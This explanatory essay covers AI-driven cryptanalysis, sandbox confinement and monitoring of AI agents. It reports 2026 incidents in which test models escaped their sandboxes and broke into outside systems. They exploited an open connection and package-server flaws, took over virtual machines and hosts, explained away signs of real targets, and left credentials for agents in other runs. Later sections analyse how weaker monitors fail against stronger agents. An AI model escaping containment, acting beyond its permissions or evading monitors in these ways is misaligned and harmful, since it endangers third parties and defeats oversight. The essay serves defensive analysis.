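In a symmetric scheme, such as AES or a keyed hash, both sides share one secret key. Green expects symmetric schemes to withstand AI better than public-key schemes do. Their designers can choose fast, deliberately messy operations that leave an attacker little structure to exploit. A public-key scheme cannot be as messy, because it needs a one-way function with a "trapdoor", a secret that lets its owner undo the function. Only a handful of mathematical objects offer this, and too few people have studied them to rule out good attacks that nobody has found yet. AI could also help designers strengthen symmetric ciphers.

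The July results partly support this view. Similar effort and spending took less than three bits from a weakened AES and at least 42 bits from the full-size versions of HAWK. But some other symmetric ciphers did much worse than AES. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview recovered a 13-round key with fewer than 2^30 messages, in under an hour on a desktop computer. SpoC, which was completely broken, is also symmetric. Green's argument is strongest for ciphers that many people have tried to break. It dates from July, before the December disclosures, which did concern algorithms in use.

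### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A *3-SAT* problem is a list of conditions on *n* variables that can each be true or false. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination of values takes 2^*n* steps, and the best earlier algorithms needed about 1.31^*n*. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that exponential growth is unavoidable, so that for some constant δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on the hardest cases.

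OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. A stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, was also refuted.

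Many other problems have been proved hard on the condition that one of these hypotheses is true, and those proofs no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. One of the best known concerns edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. If SETH were true, no algorithm could compute it in much less than quadratic time. The refutation removes the main reason for thinking that no faster algorithm exists, but it does not provide one.

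Deployed cryptography did not rest on the hypothesis. Engineers choose key sizes from the best known attacks on particular problems, such as factoring, and those problems could be easy even if 3-SAT were hard. Still, anyone can rewrite the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm might have helped attackers. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, works out what it does to one family of lattice problems. The document names ChatGPT as its writer, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. Building on a theorem from the recent preprints, it reaches a running time of

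2^(O(*N*/√log *N*)),

where *N* is the size of the rewritten problem.

This is *subexponential*, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *N*, but only slightly, since the square root reaches 10 only when *N* is about 2^100. The rewriting also makes the problem bigger. Suppose the search for a 128-bit key becomes a problem of size 10,000. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives about 2^2,700 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. The new method can be faster only for problems with an unusually compact rewriting, and Smart's document finds no realistic size at which it overtakes the old ones.

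Elliptic curves, which secure many log signatures and key agreements, are also affected in theory. Their security depends on the *discrete logarithm problem*, in which an attacker sees the result of adding a point on the curve to itself many times and must work out how many. According to kjfriedo's Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, posted a subexponential algorithm for this problem at the end of October. Cryptographers had believed that for well-chosen curves the work grows exponentially with the key length. A subexponential algorithm disproves this for very long keys, but by itself is little evidence about the security of a 256-bit key.

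### Structured and unstructured lattices

Many lattice schemes hide a secret in a large set of equations with small errors added. In an unstructured lattice, the numbers in these equations are independent of one another, while in a structured lattice, a few numbers determine the rest by an algebraic rule. This saves space but gives attackers a pattern they can try to exploit. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. Until late 2026, the best known attacks on both kinds of lattice took exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

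Associated Press' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers on lattices on 30 November, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. For a fixed number of algebraic components, each of size *n*, the algorithm takes *n*^(O(log *n*)) steps. This growth, called *quasi-polynomial*, is far slower than exponential.

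An attack's running time can grow slowly with *n* and still be far too long to be practical. The running time here is 2^(*c* × (log *n*)^2) for some constant *c*, with logarithms to base two. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64*c* to 81*c*, whereas an exponential attack's exponent would double. But if *c* were 16, the attack would already need more than 2^1,000 steps at *n* = 256. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG is a recently formed body of academic cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running times as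 longer than the life of the galaxy and says the quantum computers required do not exist.

The way ML-KEM and ML-DSA scale also makes the new algorithm less effective. Both keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, and the attack's exponent rises with the number of components.

Anthropic said it had found no better attack on any mainstream unstructured lattice scheme, with or without a quantum computer. Other findings in the papers strengthen the theory behind these schemes, and CIRG considers all of this meaningful evidence that they are secure. The papers therefore give a reason to trust structured lattices somewhat less and unstructured ones somewhat more.

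Valsorda is reassured even about the structured standards, because the AI companies are evidently attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and the best they have found is a purely theoretical result. This argument assumes that the companies have published their best result. They were withholding some results, but said on 5 December that these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which supports Valsorda's argument. CIRG is more cautious. It expects the attack to improve in the near future, and says it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, at the highest security level each application can support, and asks NIST to standardise more public-key schemes with different foundations.

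### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are unrelated to the four lattice papers.

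The statement does not name the affected schemes or specify how much computation an attack now requires, and the companies are not publishing their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

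Specialists have tried to infer the rest from the NSA's wording. Valsorda concludes that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384 might do for an interim period. This inference relies on the list of older algorithms that the NSA still tolerates. Hurst objects that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the list would look the same with or without a new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, says the company received a briefing and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Hurst seems right about the list, so the case for worrying about elliptic curves now rests more on Prince's remark and the official statements.

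*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation that a new algorithm cuts the security level of an *N*-bit elliptic-curve key from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3 and does not affect RSA. A 256-bit key would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and breaking it would take 2^43 times less work. P-384 would have 128 bits. Cook estimates that the energy to break one 256-bit key would cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Nobody with knowledge of the findings has confirmed any of this. If the rumour is true, the attack would be less impressive in theory than the Bochum algorithm, because the work it requires still grows exponentially, but much more serious in practice, because it weakens keys that people use.

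The two companies have said enough to rule out faster computers and software bugs as the explanation, but not enough to show whether their models found a new idea or combined old ones, as with HAWK.

### A conjecture proved, and weak designs caught early

AI has also supported one belief about hardness. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products, and the number of products grows rapidly with the size of the table. A shortcut computes the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in about *n*^3 steps. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which they write as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of this conjecture, both with versions for the proof checker Lean,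 as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Nobody can build a signature scheme on this theorem yet. It covers only programs that add and multiply whole numbers or fractions, but an attacker's computer can also manipulate individual bits. It concerns the permanent in general, but a signature scheme needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to break. It also does not give the number of steps needed to break a key of any particular size. Still, the proof shows that a more capable mathematician, human or artificial, can sometimes confirm that a problem is hard.

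The timing of the breaks has also mostly favoured defenders. HAWK, SpoC and KINDI failed before anyone depended on them. In its report on the second round of the competition, NIST had asked researchers to look harder at the assumption that later failed in HAWK. In 2022, human cryptanalysts similarly broke SIKE, another late-stage candidate, in about an hour on a laptop. Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing its public-key schemes and can still change its choices. The weaknesses disclosed in December, however, are in schemes that people already use.

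Checking such results is now a bottleneck. Anybody can run the HAWK attack to check whether it recovers a key, but the seven-round AES attack requires too much computation to run. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. On NIST's public mailing list, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target.

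### The coding agent's log, approvals and weights

No published result from 2026 breaks a full-strength cipher, hash or signature scheme that the company would be likely to use. In each disclosed case, people had asked a model to look for weaknesses. No case involved an overseen system forging its own log or approvals, so the cases are evidence of capability but not of intent.

The company's hash chain and keyed approval messages are the least affected. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1, an older hash function, and no result against SHA-256. A tenfold gain removes a little over three bits of security. The cipher on the stored weights is in a similar position if it is full AES.

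The log's signature is in more doubt if it uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. But even at Cook's lowest figure of $10 million a key, an attacker who wanted to impersonate an approved machine would do better to extract the key from its security chip, which Garrett guesses is far cheaper. Key agreement offers no such alternative, because the two machines normally delete their temporary secrets after each session. Someone who recorded the transfer of the weights to a rented data centre may therefore have to solve the curve problem to decrypt it. Some models are worth far more than $100 million, so if the rumour is true, a recording made in 2025 may already be worth the expense.

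Christiano's encrypted box is the use most exposed to the lattice papers, because practical homomorphic encryption usually relies on a single structured component with *n* in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the new quantum algorithm's advantage grows with *n*. CIRG's resource estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it is not yet known how much the result weakens such a box.

The company also cannot tell which of its schemes have survived a serious attack by the strongest models and which no model has attacked. If no attack on SHA-256 has been reported, for example, a model may have worked on it for months and failed, or may have given up on the first day, as Mythos Preview did with AES. CIRG has asked the AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

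## Sandboxes and the parts that must work for them to hold

The coding agent's sandbox holds only if every part of its trusted base works, so nobody can state its strength in bits. Anyone who relies on the sandbox needs a list of those parts, and computer scientists have known since the 1970s that it is hard to make such a list complete.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Operating systems could already prevent the program from opening files it had no permission to read. Lampson asked how to prevent it from passing on the data it did have permission to read, and called this the *confinement problem*. A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers has them as evidence.

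The coding agent is in the same position as that program. It needs the company's source code to do its work, and the company wants only code for review to leave the sandbox.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. *Storage channels* are places where one program can write and another can read, such as a shared file. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program has to produce anyway. Lampson's example was the bill for the program's services. The program's owner sees the bill, and the amounts could hide data. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody designed for communication. For example, a program could switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed.

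Even a very faint covert channel works. If an observer reads each one-bit signal correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, for a small ε, information theory gives the channel a capacity of about

2ε² / ln 2

bits per signal. For an observer who is right 51% of the time, that is 0.00029 bits. At 1,000 signals a second, a 128-bit key would leak in about seven and a half minutes, whereas a terabyte of model weights would take nearly 900,000 years.

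The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A weaker rule, *transitivity*, requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To deserve that trust, its designers would have to list every channel through which information could leak and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A channel exists wherever one program can affect something that another can observe, so designers create channels unintentionally when they let programs share memory, disks and processors for efficiency.

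Lampson also suggested limiting the rate of a covert channel, which takes fewer resources than closing it. Based on the figures above, such a limit protects large files much better than it protects short keys.

### Six layers and their assumptions

A modern sandbox combines several mechanisms. The *kernel*, the core program of the operating system, gives the agent's processes a limited set of permissions. A *container* also gives them their own view of files and network, but shares its kernel with everything else on the machine. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so to escape, code inside it would also have to get past the software that imitates the computer. Network rules determine which other machines the agent can reach.

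| Layer | Assumption | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The operating system refuses every request outside the agent's permissions | The agent opens a test file that it has no permission to read |
| Container or virtual machine | Code inside cannot take control of the machine that hosts it | A process that the agent started turns up on the host |
| Kernel | The kernel has no flaw that the agent can use | Somebody publishes a flaw in the installed version |
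| Processor | The chip keeps programs apart, and its timing reveals no secrets | One program recovers a secret planted in another's memory |
| Network rules | Traffic reaches only approved machines, and none of them passes it on | A message from inside the sandbox arrives at an outside test server |
| People | The settings match their description, and staff act on warnings | An audit finds a setting that differs, or a warning that staff let pass |

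The kernel enforces both the process limits and the container, so one kernel flaw can disable both. Every software layer relies on the processor. Network rules are more independent if a separate machine enforces them, because an agent that takes over its own machine cannot change them.

The observations in the right-hand column can show that an assumption is false, but their absence doesn't show that it is true. An engineer who tries to reach an outside server from the sandbox and fails has ruled out only one path, whereas a proof can cover every path through a piece of software.

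### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small kernel whose developers completed its main proof in 2009. They later extended it from the kernel's C code to the machine code that runs on the processor. If B stands for the set of all possible behaviours, the proofs together establish that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

The machine code therefore cannot do anything the specification rules out, such as letting a program change data without permission. A computer checks every step of the argument, so nobody has to trust the developers' reasoning.

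The seL4 team reports that no one has found a functional error in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the team found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These results are self-reported, but the contrast is striking because the same people wrote both kinds of code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the team takes for granted. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, and there are also about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must behave as the team modelled it, and no attached device may overwrite the kernel by writing to memory directly. Users have duties too. The proof that one program cannot alter another's data holds only if nobody has given the first program permission to do so. A careless administrator can therefore undo the isolation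 without contradicting the proof.

The proof that secrets do not leak needs one more assumption. In simplified form, it shows that

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t),

where s ~ t means that an observer cannot tell state s of the machine from state t. Take two machines that differ only in a secret the observer cannot see. If the rule holds at every step, the observer never notices a difference. Everything then depends on what the model allows the observer to see, and seL4's model leaves out how long operations take. The team has been open about this. Slides from the institute where it worked, NICTA (2013), state that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels".

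### Spectre

Five years later, researchers showed how much a processor's timing can reveal. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and the program continues normally. *SoK* (2021), a survey of defences, explains that the discarded work still leaves traces. Data that the processor fetched while guessing stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Cached data arrives sooner than other data, so a program that measures delays can work out what the processor accessed.

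*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes experiments in which one program used this effect to read another program's entire memory, including its secrets. The researchers also used it to get past the sandbox that web browsers put around code on web pages.

Every step of the seL4 proof remained valid. The results about correct behaviour and unauthorised changes do not depend on timing, and the result about secrets still holds for every channel in the model. But the belief that a real processor has no other channels that matter was wrong. It had been wrong for as long as processors had used speculative execution, so Spectre revealed an old weakness. The seL4 team had openly told users which part of the guarantee to doubt, though it could not tell them what researchers would find there.

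If the company's coding agent runs on the same processor as the program that signs the log, the agent may be able to learn the signing key through the shared cache, even if the kernel is perfect. Moving the key to a separate machine removes the shared cache.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models had broken into real outside systems from environments that should have contained them. Both companies had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse in order to measure the models' hacking skills. That left the test environment as the main protection for outsiders.

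Anthropic's cases all came from exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the environments, had left the environments connected to the internet. The assumption that failed, that the settings match their description, belongs to the last row of the table.

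Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained access to three organisations' systems. In one, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 real systems ran a malicious package that the model had published. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

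The review had missed some runs with internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then had software and an AI model scan about 481 million records, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. The earliest known run happened about six months before anyone noticed the open connection.

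The operators also expected a model to stop if it saw signs of a real target, but once outside the sandbox, only one of the three models in the July report did. At first Anthropic said the models attacked because they sincerely but mistakenly believed that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. The false statement about internet access may have made this easier. Anthropic now advises testers to write the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

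Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its partners to verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation. The same post mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they were not relying on a closed sandbox.

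### An unknown flaw in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's environment had no open connection to the outside. Its agents could install software packages only through a package server that OpenAI ran using another company's software. The server fetched the packages from public sources. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, it had to be either confined or trusted, and it could not be fully confined because it had to reach those sources.

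That trust was misplaced. OpenAI (2026) reported that the server's software contained a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and that the models found it and used it to reach the internet. The models were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

OpenAI's later technical report gives the dates. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort security alerts. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 19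 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its own network. The next day, OpenAI's investigators connected the two cases when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

A single unknown flaw does not explain everything that went wrong. According to OpenAI, other layers failed as well:

| Layer | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine | On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes |
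| Network rules | The rules refused one of these agents a direct connection, but it got out through the package server |
| Kernel | On 19 July agents took over a host machine by means of a kernel flaw that was already public |
| People | On 27 June staff investigated an alert about agents misusing the package server and advised that the test need not stop |

The server's software was also under suspicion before July. An internal team had seen agents obtain forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 5 July, after the server had broken down, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents escaped again through a different flaw. OpenAI could not have known about that flaw, but by then it had good evidence that agents were searching this server for a way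 out and had found one before. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The agents had meanwhile turned the server into a storage channel of the kind Lampson described. Separate test runs shared the server, and agents in one run left messages there, including credentials and techniques, for agents in other runs. OpenAI had not planned for any communication between runs.

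Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models involved also broke out of its controlled environment on other occasions, without entering another company's systems. OpenAI did not say when.

### Where an agent's skill makes the difference

An open connection is there for any agent that tries it. A hidden flaw matters only if somebody finds it. Suppose that an agent needs T hours on average to find a way out, and that its search is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that it succeeds within t hours is then

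1 − e^(−t/T).

Suppose a hidden flaw would take one agent 10,000 hours to find, on average, and its successor 100 hours. In a single 20-hour test, the older agent has a 0.2% chance of finding it and the newer one 18%. Over 100 such tests, the older agent's chance rises to 18%, while the newer one is practically certain to find it. If the sandbox has an open connection, both agents need only minutes. These numbers are invented, and real searches are less regular, but the example shows why a sandbox with a hidden flaw can look sound for years and then fail soon after a new model arrives.

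The two companies' reports are consistent with this. OpenAI's models used substantial computing to find their way out. Anthropic's models went through an open path, then got into the outside systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Skill still affected the harm, since a much weaker agent with the same open connection would probably not have kept up an attack for a day.

Configuration errors may also be the more common problem. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found various wrong settings that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tools. Wrong settings are also easier to look for. Before each run, a program can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. This check works as well for a strong agent as for a weak one, but no comparable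 check exists for undiscovered flaws.

AI systems quickly got better at finding such flaws in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Red Hat, an Anthropic researcher using a different Claude model found a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel on 3 April. Most containers run on Linux kernels, so any that relied on the affected code had depended on a false assumption all along. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but by 13 May the UK AI Security Institute had found a generally available model to be about as good at finding vulnerabilities, according to Schneier (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

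In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), however, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, sees no evidence that Mythos finds more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools did. The maintainer suspects that much of the excitement was marketing. But curl's developers had already used several such tools and fixed what they found, which the maintainer says makes new flaws harder to find. Curl is therefore a weak test of Mythos, though its record does suggest that steady repair works.

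### AI-written proofs of software

Better search helps defenders as well as attackers, and defenders can also use AI to prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. Until recently this was too much work for most software; verifying seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

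The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test program passes an input to part of a library and checks for a crash. Claude proved that these programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and every input under 64 megabytes. There are about 2^537,000,000 such inputs, so testing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

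No person will read all of the proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a small, separately verified program checks the result. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they meant.

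These proofs share some of seL4's limits. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so the guarantee could fail on a processor that departs from the model, even though the proof is still valid. They also establish less than the seL4 proofs do, because a library can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. In June, agents at OpenAI gained control of the package server because it granted administrator rights to a request that it should have refused. The server did not crash, so a proof that it could not crash would not have prevented this. Excluding the error would have required specifying exactly who may do what on the server and proving that the software obeys. No proof about software would have helped with Anthropic's open connection.

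### Whether defenders gain as fast

A developer testing its own new model has a large advantage over most defenders because it has the model before anyone else does. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have each model search its own sandbox for weaknesses before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. Any flaws the model finds can then be fixed before the evaluation. If it finds none, that is less reassuring, because it may have given up early, as Mythos Preview at first did with AES, or may not have tried its best.

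Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Red Hat says discovery is only half the work, because engineers still have to decide which reports describe real threats and then fix the flaws. The kernel flaw at OpenAI, for example, was public knowledge before the agents used it. Defenders may also lack access to the strongest tools when they need them. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to switch to an open model on its own machines.

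The size of the trusted base may matter more than any of this. An agent needs one usable flaw, or a few in sequence, while the defender has to remove all of them. For a component of 10,000 lines that rarely changes, AI-written proofs could plausibly put defenders permanently ahead, at least against flaws in the software itself. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and developers change it every day. Nobody has shown that proofs can keep up with that, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest that attackers made gains before defenders did on systems that large.

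A company can make its trusted base smaller without waiting for better proofs. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes. It also began to require virtual machines for high-risk work, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. The company with the coding agent could copy an approved set of packages into the sandbox before each run and block connections to any package server. Some of the agent's tasks would then fail because they needed packages the engineers had not foreseen.

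## Monitors that are weaker than what they watch

The model that reviews the coding agent's work can be worse at writing code than the agent, because it only has to recognise harm in a change it is given, which can be much easier. Factoring is an extreme case, because one multiplication is enough to check an answer that may be infeasible to find.

In code review, no single calculation proves that a change is harmless, so the reviewer has to think of every way it might do damage, while an author who wants to cause damage needs only one. The reviewer can also have all the evidence it needs and misread it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares an ideal monitor with real monitors of limited capacity, which extract less information from the same text. The company can collect more evidence if some is missing, but that won't help a monitor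 that misreads what it has.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, grade security analyses that open models had written. For each of 59 tasks, the jury received the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and the reference answer. Its verdicts on DeepSeek-14B, a small open model, matched the human ones 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across three open models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

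One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but such an overwrite is impossible because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Two people who labelled the analyses agreed with each other moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15.

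The sample is small, and stricter instructions made the jury reject almost everything instead. Still, the jury could not reliably grade DeepSeek-14B's work, even though GPT-5.4 is far more capable than DeepSeek-14B. General ability is therefore a poor guide to the capability gap on the relevant task, even when the monitor is the stronger model overall.

### What can make up for lower ability

A weaker monitor can still be effective if it has other advantages over the agent. For example, it may have access to the agent's *reasoning text*, also called its chain of thought, which the agent writes while working towards an answer or action. It may also have access to the agent's *activations*, the numbers the agent computes internally.

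| Advantage | How it helps the reviewing model | How the company can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| More time | It can spend an hour on a change that took the agent a minute | The agent writes more code than the company can afford to review |
| Reasoning text | It can see a plan before the agent carries it out | The agent needs fewer written steps, or gains control over what it writes |
| Activations | A probe, a small program trained on these numbers, may detect what the text omits | A new agent represents ideas differently, and old probes stop working |
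| Information the agent lacks | The company knows which tasks are tests | The agent learns to recognise tests |
| Many samples | A pattern may show up over hundreds of changes | One harmful change is enough, or the monitor misses all of them for the same reason |
| Power to stop an action | It can hold back a change on mere suspicion | The change takes effect before the review ends, or false alarms wear the engineers out |

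The value of many samples depends on why the monitor misses harmful changes. Suppose it catches each one with probability 0.8 and its misses are independent. Three harmful changes would then all get through with probability 0.2^3, or 0.8%. But a monitor that cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time, and a second monitor built from a similar model may miss it too.

A faster agent can overwhelm the engineers who review a monitor's alerts, even if the monitor's accuracy stays the same. If the agent makes 10,000 changes a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the engineers get about 100 false alerts. If the agent works ten times as fast, they get about 1,000. If only one alert that month is for a harmful change, the engineers can reasonably expect the next alert to be false.

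There is also a tradeoff between how long a monitor can take and whether it can stop an action. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen describes how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. A version of GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reads each session's full history, including the reasoning text, within 30 minutes of the session's end. The system covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. A review after the session can be thorough, but it comes too late to stop anything that has already taken effect. A monitor that must approve every action in advance has to be quick to avoid long delays for the agent's users.

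The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers lose first-hand command of work that an AI system does for them, and so become less able to catch its mistakes. If so, the capability gap widens because reviewers get worse as well as because AI systems get better. Theorists have also proved that a filter with far less computation than the model it guards cannot reliably block everything harmful, though the proof rests on a computational hardness assumption.

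### A guard against a stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how fast oversight fails as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent, usually a more capable one, who tries to get past it. To measure skill they use Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess. A guard with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

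p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

At equal scores, the guard wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1, so the guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. The guard's chance of winning is 24% if the opponent leads by 200 points and 1% if it leads by 800.

These are scores for skill at one particular game. Each model played as guard against every model in the opponent's role, and received a separate score for each role. The researchers then compared the scores with general capability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected three phases. Below some level of general capability, g₁, a model cannot play at all and its score is flat. Above a second level, g₂, it plays as well as anyone can and its score is flat again. In between, the score rises in a straight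 line:

game score = starting score + α × (g − g₁),

where g is general capability and α is the slope. Suppose guard and opponent are evenly matched when their general capability is equal, and then the opponent gains 400 general points. With a slope of 1, this is a 400-point lead in the game, and the guard wins 9% of the time. With a slope of one half, the guard wins 24%, and with a slope of 2, only 1%.

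All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Once models had found this strategy, further general capability did not improve their play. If an oversight task had such a ceiling and the guard had reached it, greater capability would not help its opponent.

None of the four games that stand in for real oversight has a known strategy like this.

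| Game | The guard's task | As general capability rises | Guards' success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find the one secret Mafia member among them | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
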